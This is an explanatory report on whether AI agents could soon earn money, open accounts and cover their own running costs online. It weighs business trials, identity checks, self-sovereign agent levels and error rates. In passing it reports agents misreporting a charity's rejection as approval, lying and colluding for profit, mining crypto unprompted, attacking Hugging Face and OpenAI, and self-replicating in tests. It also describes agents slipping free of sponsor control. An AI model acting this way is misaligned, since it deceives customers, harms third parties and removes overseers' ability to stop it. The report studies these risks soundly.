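# Whether AI agents could open businesses, register accounts and earn money online by themselves

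## What the claim says and what an agent would need

Some people who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) expect AI agents to start earning money on the internet by themselves fairly soon. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, email or a bank account. It takes many steps towards a goal without a person choosing each one. The claim usually takes one of three forms. In the first, an agent registers for bounties, which are payments that a firm or project offers to anyone who completes a stated task, such as finding a security flaw or fixing code. In the second, it runs a spam operation, sending thousands of messages and making money from the few that succeed. In the third and most ambitious, it founds a business. In all three, the agent keeps the proceeds and spends them for its own purposes.

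Parts of this already happen. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) states that agents with access to digital money can set up businesses, draft contracts and exchange funds. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each. The models produced 2,797 spam emails and no revenue. In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that an agent that funds, copies and adapts itself without human involvement is a near-term possibility. The dispute is over whether an agent could combine these abilities and cover its running costs from its own income.

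### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that turns some of its output into actions. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes how this works in the AI Village, a long-running project. Its 27 agents, each with a virtual computer, work on goals such as opening merchandise shops. A session starts with a prompt containing the agent's role, its tools, its current goal, recent messages and a file of notes from earlier sessions. The model writes out some reasoning and then picks one action, such as a click, a scroll or a message to the group. The program carries out the action, the model reads the result, and the cycle starts again. After 40 actions the agent chooses what to add to its notes, and it condenses them when they grow too long.

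An agent that runs a shop for a month therefore works in many short sessions linked by notes, and a mistake in the notes carries forward. Kozobarich gives a commercial example, in which the Village agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded it as a sign of approval, and by the end of the campaign they were telling prospects that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

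An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it instructions. The instructions can be short. Entrepreneur's *Small Business Owners Are Now Overseeing Entire Teams of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, a platform on which users state a goal and the software breaks it into tasks. One user, a bankruptcy lawyer, has agents working in his practice under his name. They handle client intake, sort his email by urgency and sometimes write to clients without him.

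### One small sale, step by step

Selling a cheap digital product is about as simple as a business can be, so it is a good way to see what an agent would need. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is a website where an AI agent sells a $39 guide to running agents like itself. It has a budget of $100 and a target of $10,000 in revenue within 60 days. By the end of the second day, it had drawn 24 visitors and sold nothing.

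Coming up with a product idea takes only skill, and models can generate business ideas at almost no cost. Finding an idea that somebody will pay for is harder, partly because customers can get much of what an agent writes by asking a chatbot. According to the day-two log at Running Unattended, another AI-run business with similar goods was about 200 days old and still showed no revenue.

Setting up the website also takes skill, which current models have. It requires an account with a hosting firm and a few dollars for the server and web address, so this is the first step where the agent needs a way to pay.

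An agent would need skill, accounts and money to find customers. Advertising costs money, and posting on social media requires accounts. Qu and colleagues point out that social media platforms often detect and ban automated users. Unsolicited email is cheaper, but Running Unattended's rules forbid it.

An agent needs more than skill to take card payments. A payment processor such as Stripe collects the $39 and passes it to a bank account. Before opening an account, both the processor and the bank demand proof that the applicant is a real person or company, a check that banks call "know your customer". BaseAcross' *US business accounts by country* covers 17 providers of US business accounts, and the firm read the published rules of 16 of them in November 2026. Seven of the 17 ask for a US address, a US-based owner or a Social Security number. The count deserves some caution because BaseAcross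 sells company formation to founders abroad. An agent would have trouble with the other ten providers too, since each expects an applicant that legally exists.

*The Agent Economy* (2026), a paper that proposes a separate financial infrastructure for agents, explains that bank accounts, property and contracts all presuppose a legal person. A legal person is a human or an organisation that the law allows to own things, sign agreements and be sued, and software has no such status. Even if someone sets up a shell company around an agent, the paper adds, the arrangement still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

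In Running Unattended, as is usual, a human opened the accounts, handed over a prepaid card and left the agent to run on its own. An agent's sponsor is whoever supplies its accounts, money and computing. The sponsor is often also the operator, the person who instructs the agent, but they can be different people.

An agent could avoid some of the need for a bank by using a crypto wallet. This is an account on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single firm runs. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the money in it. Holding a wallet requires no identity check, so an agent can hold one in a way that it cannot hold a bank account. Qu and colleagues note that some services already sell model use and server time for cryptocurrency. However, the buyer of a $39 guide will probably want to pay by card, and firms that change cryptocurrency into dollars generally check their customers' identities.

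Delivering a digital file is easy and takes an email account. A physical product would also require suppliers, carriers and contracts with them. Refunds are harder. Running Unattended promises a refund to any buyer who asks within 14 days, so the agent can't count the $39 as earned on the day of the sale. It needs money in reserve and an account that stays open. If it fails to pay a refund, the buyer can dispute the charge, and the payment processor will seek the money from the account holder. Tax again requires legal standing, because a tax return names a taxpayer, and here that can only be the human or a company that the human owns.

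Larger trials supply the same things. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real commerce, had three AI models start 15 businesses, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists what each business received at the start: $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email. Without these, the agents would have been blocked at most of the steps above before commercial skill mattered.

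### Four readings of "by itself"

The claim that an agent could earn money by itself can mean at least four different things, and people arguing about it tend to switch from one meaning to another.

On the mildest reading of the claim, the agent runs a business on accounts that a person supplied. Most of the evidence is of this kind, including all three business trials above and a small shop that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an AI agent run in its office. The shop was a preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. A good result in such a trial shows commercial ability, but not whether the agent could have started without help.

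On a stronger reading of the claim, the agent opens the accounts itself, and the evidence for this is much thinner. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email whose sender identified itself as an AI agent. Its operator had given it a server, a crypto wallet holding $4.75, a budget for model use and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. The rules barred it from borrowing the operator's identity, defeating identity checks or claiming to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. According to the email, in twenty hours barriers against automated sign-ups stopped the agent before any identity check could. This is one agent's account of one day, and a person was still paying for the server and the model.

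The claim can also mean that the agent pays its own running costs: model use, servers, paid tools, fees and failed attempts. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial spent around $2,800 on model use alone. An agent breaks even over a given period, such as a week, if its expected revenue at least equals its running costs for that period, and it is self-funding if it does this without a sponsor. An agent could break even using borrowed accounts, or open every account itself and still run out of money.

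On the last reading, the agent does all this for goals that nobody gave it. Two findings often come up here. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports research at Harvard Business School in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business for a year, with instructions to maximise profit, and turned to lying, concealment and collusion. The agents arrived at these methods themselves, but the researchers had given them the goal of profit. The case in the Axios article is closer to this reading. A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that ROME, an agent it was building, had attempted to mine cryptocurrency during training, though nobody had told it to. The finding doesn't show what the money would have been for, or whether ROME could have kept a business going for a week.

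Each of these readings needs its own evidence. If a shop made a profit through Andon Labs' bank account, that would not show whether the agent could have opened an account itself. An agent that did open one could still lose money every day, and an agent that covered all its costs might send every spare dollar to the person who launched it. Qu and colleagues limit their analysis to agents with fixed top-level objectives set by a developer. Their argument that self-sovereign agents are close is therefore about accounts, costs and survival, and does not address the agent's own goals.

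### Why income matters for catastrophic risk

Whether agents can earn money matters to the study of catastrophic risk because of what the income might lead to; an agent that only sells a few guides is no threat to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for loss of control: the systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must have a tendency to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they can do damage. The report includes permission to make financial transactions and open accounts online under the third condition.

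A model runs on rented or owned computers, and an agent with money can pay for more of them and run more copies of itself in more places. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for cloud computing services. The tests they charted used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the finding is weak evidence of what models can do in December 2026.

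An agent with money can also hire people for physical tasks it cannot do itself. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform for this kind of hiring. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that AI agents were already running real businesses and hiring staff for them.

The most distinctive worry is that an agent that covers its own costs has no sponsor who can stop it by ceasing to pay. At present, sponsors can do this if they dislike what an agent is doing or merely lose interest, and they need no technical skill or proof that anything has gone wrong. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that firms dealing with agents run "Know Your Agent" checks, which include asking what legal person ultimately stands behind the agent and who can pause it or revoke its powers. For an agent without a sponsor, both questions might have no answer.

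An agent could reach that condition without resisting anyone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that trade or sell services, receive payment into their own wallets and spend it on the computing they need to keep running, while the person behind them holds the controlling keys and takes the surplus. The paper speculates about what happens to such agents when that person dies. The Singapore Consensus raises the possibility that people deliberately release highly agentic systems.

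An agent that lost its sponsor could still be stopped by the companies it relies on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines the two technologies, lists it as a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without asking for approval, but whoever runs the servers can still switch them off, and a company that sells access to the model can withdraw it. These firms would have to notice the agent and find a reason to act against it, whereas a sponsor can stop it just by not paying a bill. How much protection is lost without a sponsor depends on how attentive the firms are and how much the agent earns, since one that clears $50 a day cannot rent much computing.

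### The time frame and the open questions

"Near term" here means roughly one to three years from December 2026, or between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. Agents may be much more capable at the end of that period than at the start, so someone could reasonably doubt the claim for 2027 but accept it for 2029. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can handle alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace held, agents would handle tasks a little over three times as long after one year and about 35 times as long after three.

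The general disagreement includes several narrower ones. People disagree about whether an agent can sell things to strangers at a profit, whether clients and bounty programmes will pay for its work, and whether spam brings in enough money before email and payment providers cut it off. Cheaper models lower an agent's running costs, but it is unsettled whether any realistic income would cover them month after month. The need for a legal person might stop an agent altogether or only slow it down. People also disagree about whether an agent that could do all of this would ever do it for a purpose that no developer or operator had given it.

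## The view that self-funding agents are close

The fullest case for expecting self-funding agents soon comes from Qu and colleagues, four computer scientists at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley. They argued in March 2026 that an agent that earns enough to cover its own expenses, copies itself and adapts would need no scientific breakthrough, because people already use the technology for each part. They do not recommend building one, and say they want others to consider the risks before someone does. They give no date or probability, so "near-term possibility" refers to what somebody could assemble from existing parts, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that somebody will.

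The view could be right even if most agents keep losing money. Hobbyists already use agents to trade and pick up freelance work, and one lasting success in a narrow line of business would be enough to confirm it.

### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources it runs on, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties:

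- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without a person overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money, computing and paid services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between computer systems, which makes it hard for any one party to shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as its surroundings change.

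An agent funded by gifts from a changing group of admirers would have no "fixed" sponsor, so it would have resource autonomy without selling anything.

The paper treats self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and describes four levels, each of which adds a property.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with tools, using a sponsor's accounts and computing | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
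| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control its own funds, buy its own services and break even | The host switches off the server, or a provider closes an account tied to someone's identity |
| 3. Persistent | Copy itself, so that losing one server no longer ends it | Several hosts keep removing it, or new prices or platform rules end its income |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own methods and code when conditions change | No single company or government controls it, so several have to act |

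An agent at level 2 can have plenty of money and still disappear if one hosting firm turns off one machine. An agent at level 3 survives if new copies appear faster than people take old ones down. The Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs trials belong at level 1 because a sponsor supplied the accounts and could have ended any of the businesses, even if it had made money.

Agents may not reach the levels in this order. Adaptation comes last, but an agent probably needs a good deal of it at level 2, because a product that sells in March may not sell in May. Agents may also learn to copy themselves well before they learn to earn money. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best success rate on simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

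Later results point the same way. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that success in contained tests by the security lab Palisade Research rose from 6% to 81% within a year, though the target machines had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) found that strong models could complete a simplified version of the process from start to finish, and Zhou and Freeman think much smaller models may be months away from doing so. Both results concern agents spreading to machines they do not pay for, so they make level 3 look closer but do not show whether an agent can earn enough to cover its costs.

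### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when its finances satisfy this condition:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

R is the agent's total revenue over the period in question. E[R] is its expected value, the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. The other side splits the running costs into five parts. Inference is the cost of running the language model, whether the agent pays for each call or rents the processors. Tools are outside software and services that charge for use. Cloud covers servers and storage, and transactions covers the fees on cryptocurrency payments. Retries are the money spent on failed attempts, such as the model calls behind work the agent has to redo.

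Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns $5 for a job such as designing a poster and pays $0.75 in running costs. If agents could reliably find work on those terms, there would be little doubt that they could fund themselves, but the figures are illustrative, not measured.

An agent can meet the condition and still go bankrupt, because the condition concerns averages. Suppose an agent spends $80 a week and has a one in five chance each week of landing a $500 job. Its expected revenue is $100 a week, $20 more than it spends. But if it starts with $300, three weeks without a job leave it with $60, too little for a fourth week. The chance of getting no job in the first three weeks is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Qu and colleagues say that an agent must hold reserves against bad luck. Somebody has to provide the first reserves, and they may need to be large if the agent's income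 is irregular.

The formula also leaves out refunds, card fees, tax and the loss on changing dollars into cryptocurrency, all of which the seller of a $39 guide would face. It has no separate term for advertising, although that could perhaps go under tools. Anyone applying the condition to a real business would have to add these costs, and a seller nobody has heard of may well spend more on finding customers than on running the model.

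### The argument that the parts exist

Qu and colleagues' case for feasibility requires an agent to keep earning and spending money, copying itself, and adapting, all at the same time. For each activity, they point to something already in use.

To make payments, an agent can hold a crypto wallet, which nobody can disable on the blockchain itself. Newer payment systems, including Google's AP2 and x402, show how software could authorise a payment without a person. Costs are also falling. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, says its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour to run. As evidence of skill, the paper cites Claude agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, with little human guidance. The agent would adapt by tracking its profits, failures and bans, proposing a change, testing it, putting it into use and reversing it if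 results get worse, much as software teams already do.

*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with an invented story. An engineer builds a coding agent as a pet project, gives it $50 and walks away. The agent bids on a freelance job to build a web page with a sign-up form, wins it for $40 and delivers a plain page that meets the client's requirements. Current models can do all the programming in the story.

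By October 2026 the argument had appeared in the business press in a sharper form. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* says that making today's agents self-sovereign is a matter of procurement, not research, because a buyer can already get the four things required: a source of income, a wallet, computing and a means of copying. That availability is the view's main strength. But in ITWeb's account, the decisions belong to "people with signing authority". The argument therefore supports the claim that a person could set up such an agent and give up control of it much more strongly than the claim that an agent could become self-sovereign without anyone's help.

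The evidence on income is the weakest. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance projects, as a sign that agents can do paid work. The Index measures the quality of the finished work, not whether an agent can find clients or get paid. They also cite a LinkedIn post whose author reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly ten cents a post, which leaves very little to pay for model use, and the figures are one person's account of one week. The paper also mentions several studies of trading agents, but research on a trading method falls short of showing that an agent can earn a steady income.

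Qu and colleagues think benchmark results show that agents can cover their costs on a range of tasks, but they accept that doing isolated tasks is very different from operating continuously across many services, and they list this gap among the current challenges. They add that an agent with money is a target for prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a web page or in an email to trick the agent into sending its funds elsewhere. An agent that adapts by itself may also overreact to a good or bad week and spoil a method that worked.

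The payment tools may be less ready than *Agents are starting to operate real systems* suggests. Catalini, Crowley and colleagues, who have good reason to be optimistic because they write for the crypto arm of an investment firm, say that wallets and digital dollars "work today". But they also call agents "effectively unbanked" and expect merchants to keep blocking them until there is a common way to establish whom an agent represents and what it may do. An agent with a working wallet can therefore still have few places to use it.

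### Objections and replies

Qu and colleagues reply to four objections, and in one version of the paper they answer a fifth.

The profit motive mostly leads developers to build agents that have an owner. The argument for building an agent that nobody controls is that the main risk to a developer's income comes from platforms, which suspend accounts, limit use and change their rules, so an agent that depends on no single platform should earn more over time. But a developer can spread an agent across many platforms and still control its money, and the paper's discussion of wallets suggests that most would. It describes three arrangements: every copy of the agent keeps what it earns, all copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer a share of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, and they note that a developer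 can leave the copies without money by emptying a shared wallet.

The case for this view is stronger when it relies on people who do not want profit. Some developers may release an agent as an open-ended experiment, much as others launched Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free software project. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a crypto wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents compete and reproduce, show that there is interest in such experiments. The comparison with free software is imperfect, since a copy of a GNU program costs nothing to keep, while an agent costs money whenever it runs. However, the view requires only a few people to release agents for reasons other than profit.

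Cloud companies, platforms and governments might prevent such agents through central control. Qu and colleagues respond that an agent can run across several providers and countries and pay from its own wallet, and they conclude that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence". That is a large concession, because most of the worry about catastrophic risk goes away if control keeps the number of such agents down to a handful. They also treat control mainly as switching agents off, but control can also keep agents from breaking even. Each banned account cuts revenue and adds to the cost of retries. An agent that nobody manages to shut down can still run out of money because too few platforms will deal with it, so control can affect whether self-funding agents exist as well as how common they are.

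One objection is that fear of lawsuits or prosecution will deter people from launching these agents. Qu and colleagues reply that this assumes a court can find an owner and hold them to account for as long as the agent runs, whereas the person behind a self-sovereign agent may have lost control of it or interest in it. People who act from ideology, curiosity or malice may not care about the legal risk anyway. Qu and colleagues seem right that the law will not deter everyone, but liability deters people mainly before launch, when there is still an identifiable person with something to lose. It also reaches the firms that sell the agent its servers and process its payments. Qu and colleagues' own proposals make sense only if liability changes what some people do. They want the law to keep holding liable anyone who materially enables or benefits from such an agent, and to allow the seizure of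 its funds, possibly alongside a limited form of legal personality.

A final objection is that a few self-sovereign agents will exist but be too rare to matter. The reply is that systems which are hard to shut down and able to copy themselves can have effects out of proportion to their number, as early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains did. But these examples include only systems that grew, and leave out the many fringe programs that never did. Botnets also grew cheaply because the victims paid for the machines, whereas an agent that pays its own bills can multiply only as fast as its profits allow. If a new copy costs $300 to set up and each agent clears $20 a week, the population doubles about every 15 weeks, and more slowly if the prices agents can charge fall. Rare agents could matter a good deal if they turned to theft or had unusually high margins, but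 honest, barely profitable ones would probably stay unimportant for a long time.

The most direct objection, which appears in only one version of the paper, is that earning enough is too hard. Qu and colleagues call this concern valid in the near term and say it helps to explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists. They reply that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, and that cheaper models and infrastructure will widen the range of profitable work. Their point about time is stronger than it looks. A human business has to pay rent and wages even in a slack month, but an agent that stops calling its model spends almost nothing, so it can wait for better conditions if its accounts stay open and something restarts it. Their argument about cost is weaker. Cheaper models also help the agent's competitors and customers, and Qu and colleagues themselves expect low-cost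 copying to push down pay for routine digital work, so revenue could fall as fast as costs.

### Rogue agents and self-sovereign agents

News reports in 2026 made self-funding agents sound closer than the evidence warrants, partly because people used "rogue" to mean several different things. A rogue agent acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it. A self-sovereign agent earns enough to cover its own costs, and no single owner can switch it off. If someone released an agent that lawfully sold translations and covered its bills for years, it would be self-sovereign but not rogue.

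In the best-known incident of the year, in July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing with its usual protections turned off attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After Hugging Face locked them out, they attacked OpenAI's own systems for several more days, until OpenAI noticed and began to shut them down. As ITWeb points out, the agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing, and somebody else was paying for every machine they touched. They were still at level 1 on the scale that Qu and colleagues propose. The incident is evidence that agents will ignore limits under some conditions, but not that they can support themselves.

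### A scenario to compare with events

Most statements of this view avoid dates. An exception is *AI 2027: Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a scenario by a blogger who writes about AI forecasting. It branches off in mid-2026 from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, a developer builds the first AI that can copy itself across the cloud in early 2026. About six months later, someone releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download and run. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately release it with starting money and instructions to earn more. By November 2026 there are around 100,000 instances. About 70% of them aim to make money, 20% wage cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% aim to cause destruction.

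Ånestrand uses "rogue" more broadly than the definition above. Most of the agents that earn income in the scenario still send money to the people who launched them, but they count as rogue because nobody can control them any longer. Others keep all the money and spend it on more copies of themselves.

November 2026 has now passed, and nothing on this scale has come to light. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October that AI systems had already broken into other computers and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remained hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby". The closest real case to the income earners may be a criminal agent caught by the security firm Symantec, which was designed to sustain itself at its victims' expense, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. That agent worked for people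 who wanted the proceeds. It is hard to see how 100,000 self-funding agents could have stayed hidden, though a few small ones could exist unnoticed.

The scenario predicted the agents' abilities better than their numbers. By May 2026, close to the scenario's date for the branch, Palisade Research had got an openly available model to copy itself between computers in contained tests. But the predicted population did not appear. If people had launched 1,000 of these agents at the start of July, the population would have had to double about every three weeks to reach 100,000 by mid-November. Unless the agents stole or were given the money, each would have had to cover its running costs and pay for a complete new copy in that time. The agents in the Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs trials did not make a profit. This suggests that money, accounts and the small number of people who want to launch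 such agents are more likely to have been the main obstacles than skill at copying.

A missed date in one scenario is weak evidence about 2028 or 2029, and Ånestrand offered the scenario to start a debate. The miss counts mainly against the idea that the open release of a capable model would be enough to start a rogue population. In later comments, Ånestrand suggested that the size of the models would limit that population to a few million at most, and that rogue agents would probably be a few months behind the best models. That lag could limit their income, because a client who can use the best model directly has little reason to pay a weaker one for the same work.

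### What would count against the view

Repeated failure under easy conditions would be evidence against this view. If agents with a sponsor's accounts and starting money were still losing money at the end of 2028, after two more years of better and cheaper models, it would be hard to believe that agents without those advantages were about to succeed. One failed business cannot refute the view, because it is a claim about what is possible, and neither can the absence of a self-funding agent today, which its holders already accept.

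Revenue falling along with costs would also count against the view, because its holders expect cheaper models to make more kinds of work profitable. The figure to watch is therefore an agent's revenue divided by its full running costs. If that ratio stayed below one while model prices dropped tenfold, it would suggest that customers were getting all the benefit.

Someone could test the claim about sponsors more directly by giving a number of agents a fixed sum, publishing their wallets and adding no more money. If nearly all of the agents stopped running within weeks of spending that sum, that would be strong evidence against self-funding in the near term. The test would have to exclude income from people who paid because the agent was a curiosity, since that income would disappear as such agents became common. The reply about central control would look much weaker if platforms closed agents'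 accounts faster as the agents improved, because agents could then become more skilled and still have fewer ways to get paid.

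## The views that agents will stay dependent on people

People who doubt that agents will soon support themselves have two different reasons. Some hold the sponsor view, that an agent will still need a sponsor because it cannot earn enough, hold accounts in its own name or work for weeks without going wrong. Others hold the misuse view. They accept that agents may make good money, but expect each one to have a fraudster, a hobbyist or an inattentive firm behind it and a goal that a person chose. Despite its name, the misuse view covers carelessness as well as malice. A person can hold both views.

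The sponsor view draws on work by people who were mostly writing about something else, and some of them want to remove the obstacles they describe.

### Competition for cheap work

An agent's main asset is a language model that anybody can rent. Suppose an agent sells posters for $5 that cost $0.75 each to make. A person can use the same model to make the same poster at the same cost and charge $3. Someone else can charge $2, and some customers will realize they can make their own. The price of anything a model does well therefore tends to fall towards the cost of running the model, which eliminates the profit that was supposed to support the agent.

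*Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026 about agents that copy themselves, takes the opposite view, arguing that agents should compete well on tasks within their abilities because they "can afford to work for much less than a human". That is true if the human does the work by hand, but much less clear if the human runs agents. Suppose somebody whose time is worth $30 an hour spends an hour a day looking after agents that finish 200 jobs. That adds 15 cents to the cost of each job. An agent without a sponsor saves the 15 cents, but it has to pay for its own server and for converting cryptocurrency, replace accounts that platforms close, and win customers despite having no track record. If those extras cost more than 15 cents a job, the person can undercut the agent.

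One commenter on the post also doubted that crypto scams would earn enough to pay for a capable agent, because it would need one of the best models, which are expensive to run.

Competition drives prices down to costs, though, and an agent only has to break even. Work that yields $20 a week may not interest anyone with a job, but it could keep an agent running if its bills came to $15. So the argument is a strong reason to doubt that agents will accumulate money or pay for many copies of themselves, but a rather weak reason to doubt that a few could cover their costs with work nobody else wants.

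### Accounts, banks and courts

As the sale of the $39 guide showed, banks and payment processors want a legal person as their customer. *The Agent Economy* adds that an agent cannot prove its reputation "without relying on a human sponsor", but treats this as a defect that new infrastructure can fix. Doubters have some reason to expect this dependence to last, because courts have so far held whoever deployed the software responsible, rather than the software itself.

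Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had offered a customer. The airline lost the case after arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google was liable for its AI search summaries. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders welcome both rulings. They ask why anyone would trust a shopping agent from Visa if Visa would not take responsibility for the agent's purchases. They add that liability could make many current uses of agents unprofitable, which they find acceptable. An agent with no person or company responsible for it would be even harder to trust, since a customer with a complaint would have nobody to sue. Careful customers and suppliers might refuse to deal with it for that reason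 alone.

This argument has a gap because, although a bank wants a person's name on the account, that person need not pay the agent's bills or watch what it does. Someone could sign once and never check on the agent again. Company law may also offer other ways to supply a name.

Some marketplaces don't require a name. The agent whose email appeared on Schneier on Security reported finding a task market for AI agents that accepted a wallet it had created seconds earlier. But the market held only about half the reward money it advertised. The only job that would pay out in time offered a $10.50 prize and required a $13.27 stake, and the agent had $4.75. If its account is accurate, the agent could have taken the job without a legal identity but needed a sponsor with a little more money.

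### Errors over weeks of work

If an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps right in a row with probability pᵗ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step therefore has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and less than a 1% chance of completing 500. An agent running a shop could easily take 500 steps in a few days.

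Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, follow the computer scientist Yann LeCun in stating that the formula assumes the chance of an error is the same at every step, and that a single error ruins the job because the agent never corrects itself. They also point out an encouraging implication of the formula, which is that a small improvement in single-step reliability can make jobs ten times as long feasible. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%.

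Their experiment tested only how well models carry out instructions. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number beside each, then had them look up words and keep a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but among those that answered without first writing out their reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Their accuracy per step also declined during the task. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, so the simple formula was too optimistic for these models. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go. All of these models are old by December 2026 standards.

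Evidence from more realistic tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that METR's results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure per minute. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this idea in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed that the risk falls during a task. In Hamilton's model, an agent that completes tasks of length T half the time completes a task of length t with probability

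0.5^((t/T)^k)

A constant risk means k = 1. Agents have a k of about 0.6 and humans about 0.37. For a job four times as long as T, the success rate is 6% under a constant risk, 20% for agents and 31% for humans. Agents therefore succeed at long jobs more often than a constant risk would imply, though their success rate still drops more than that of humans. They also fail at short jobs more often than a constant risk would imply.

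T has also grown quickly. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach about ten weeks by the end of 2027. If k is still near 0.6, a model with a T of one week would already finish a month-long job about one time in five.

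Doubters can reply that running a business is messier than taking a test. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI handled inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Models also remain weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Deciding what to sell, and to whom, is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

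### What repair does to the argument

The 37% figure assumes that an agent never notices a mistake. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step leaves lasting damage falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With 99% reliability per step, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired error becomes:

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
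| 33% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 55% | 64% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The 33% and 55% rows are close to what researchers have measured. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. At those rates, repair saves many 100-step jobs but almost no 1,000-step jobs. But the agents ran on models from 2025 and early 2026, and repair was already improving. On the same tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64.4%. Fixing only some errors did not seem to help much. Agents finished 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired some, and 21% when they repaired none.

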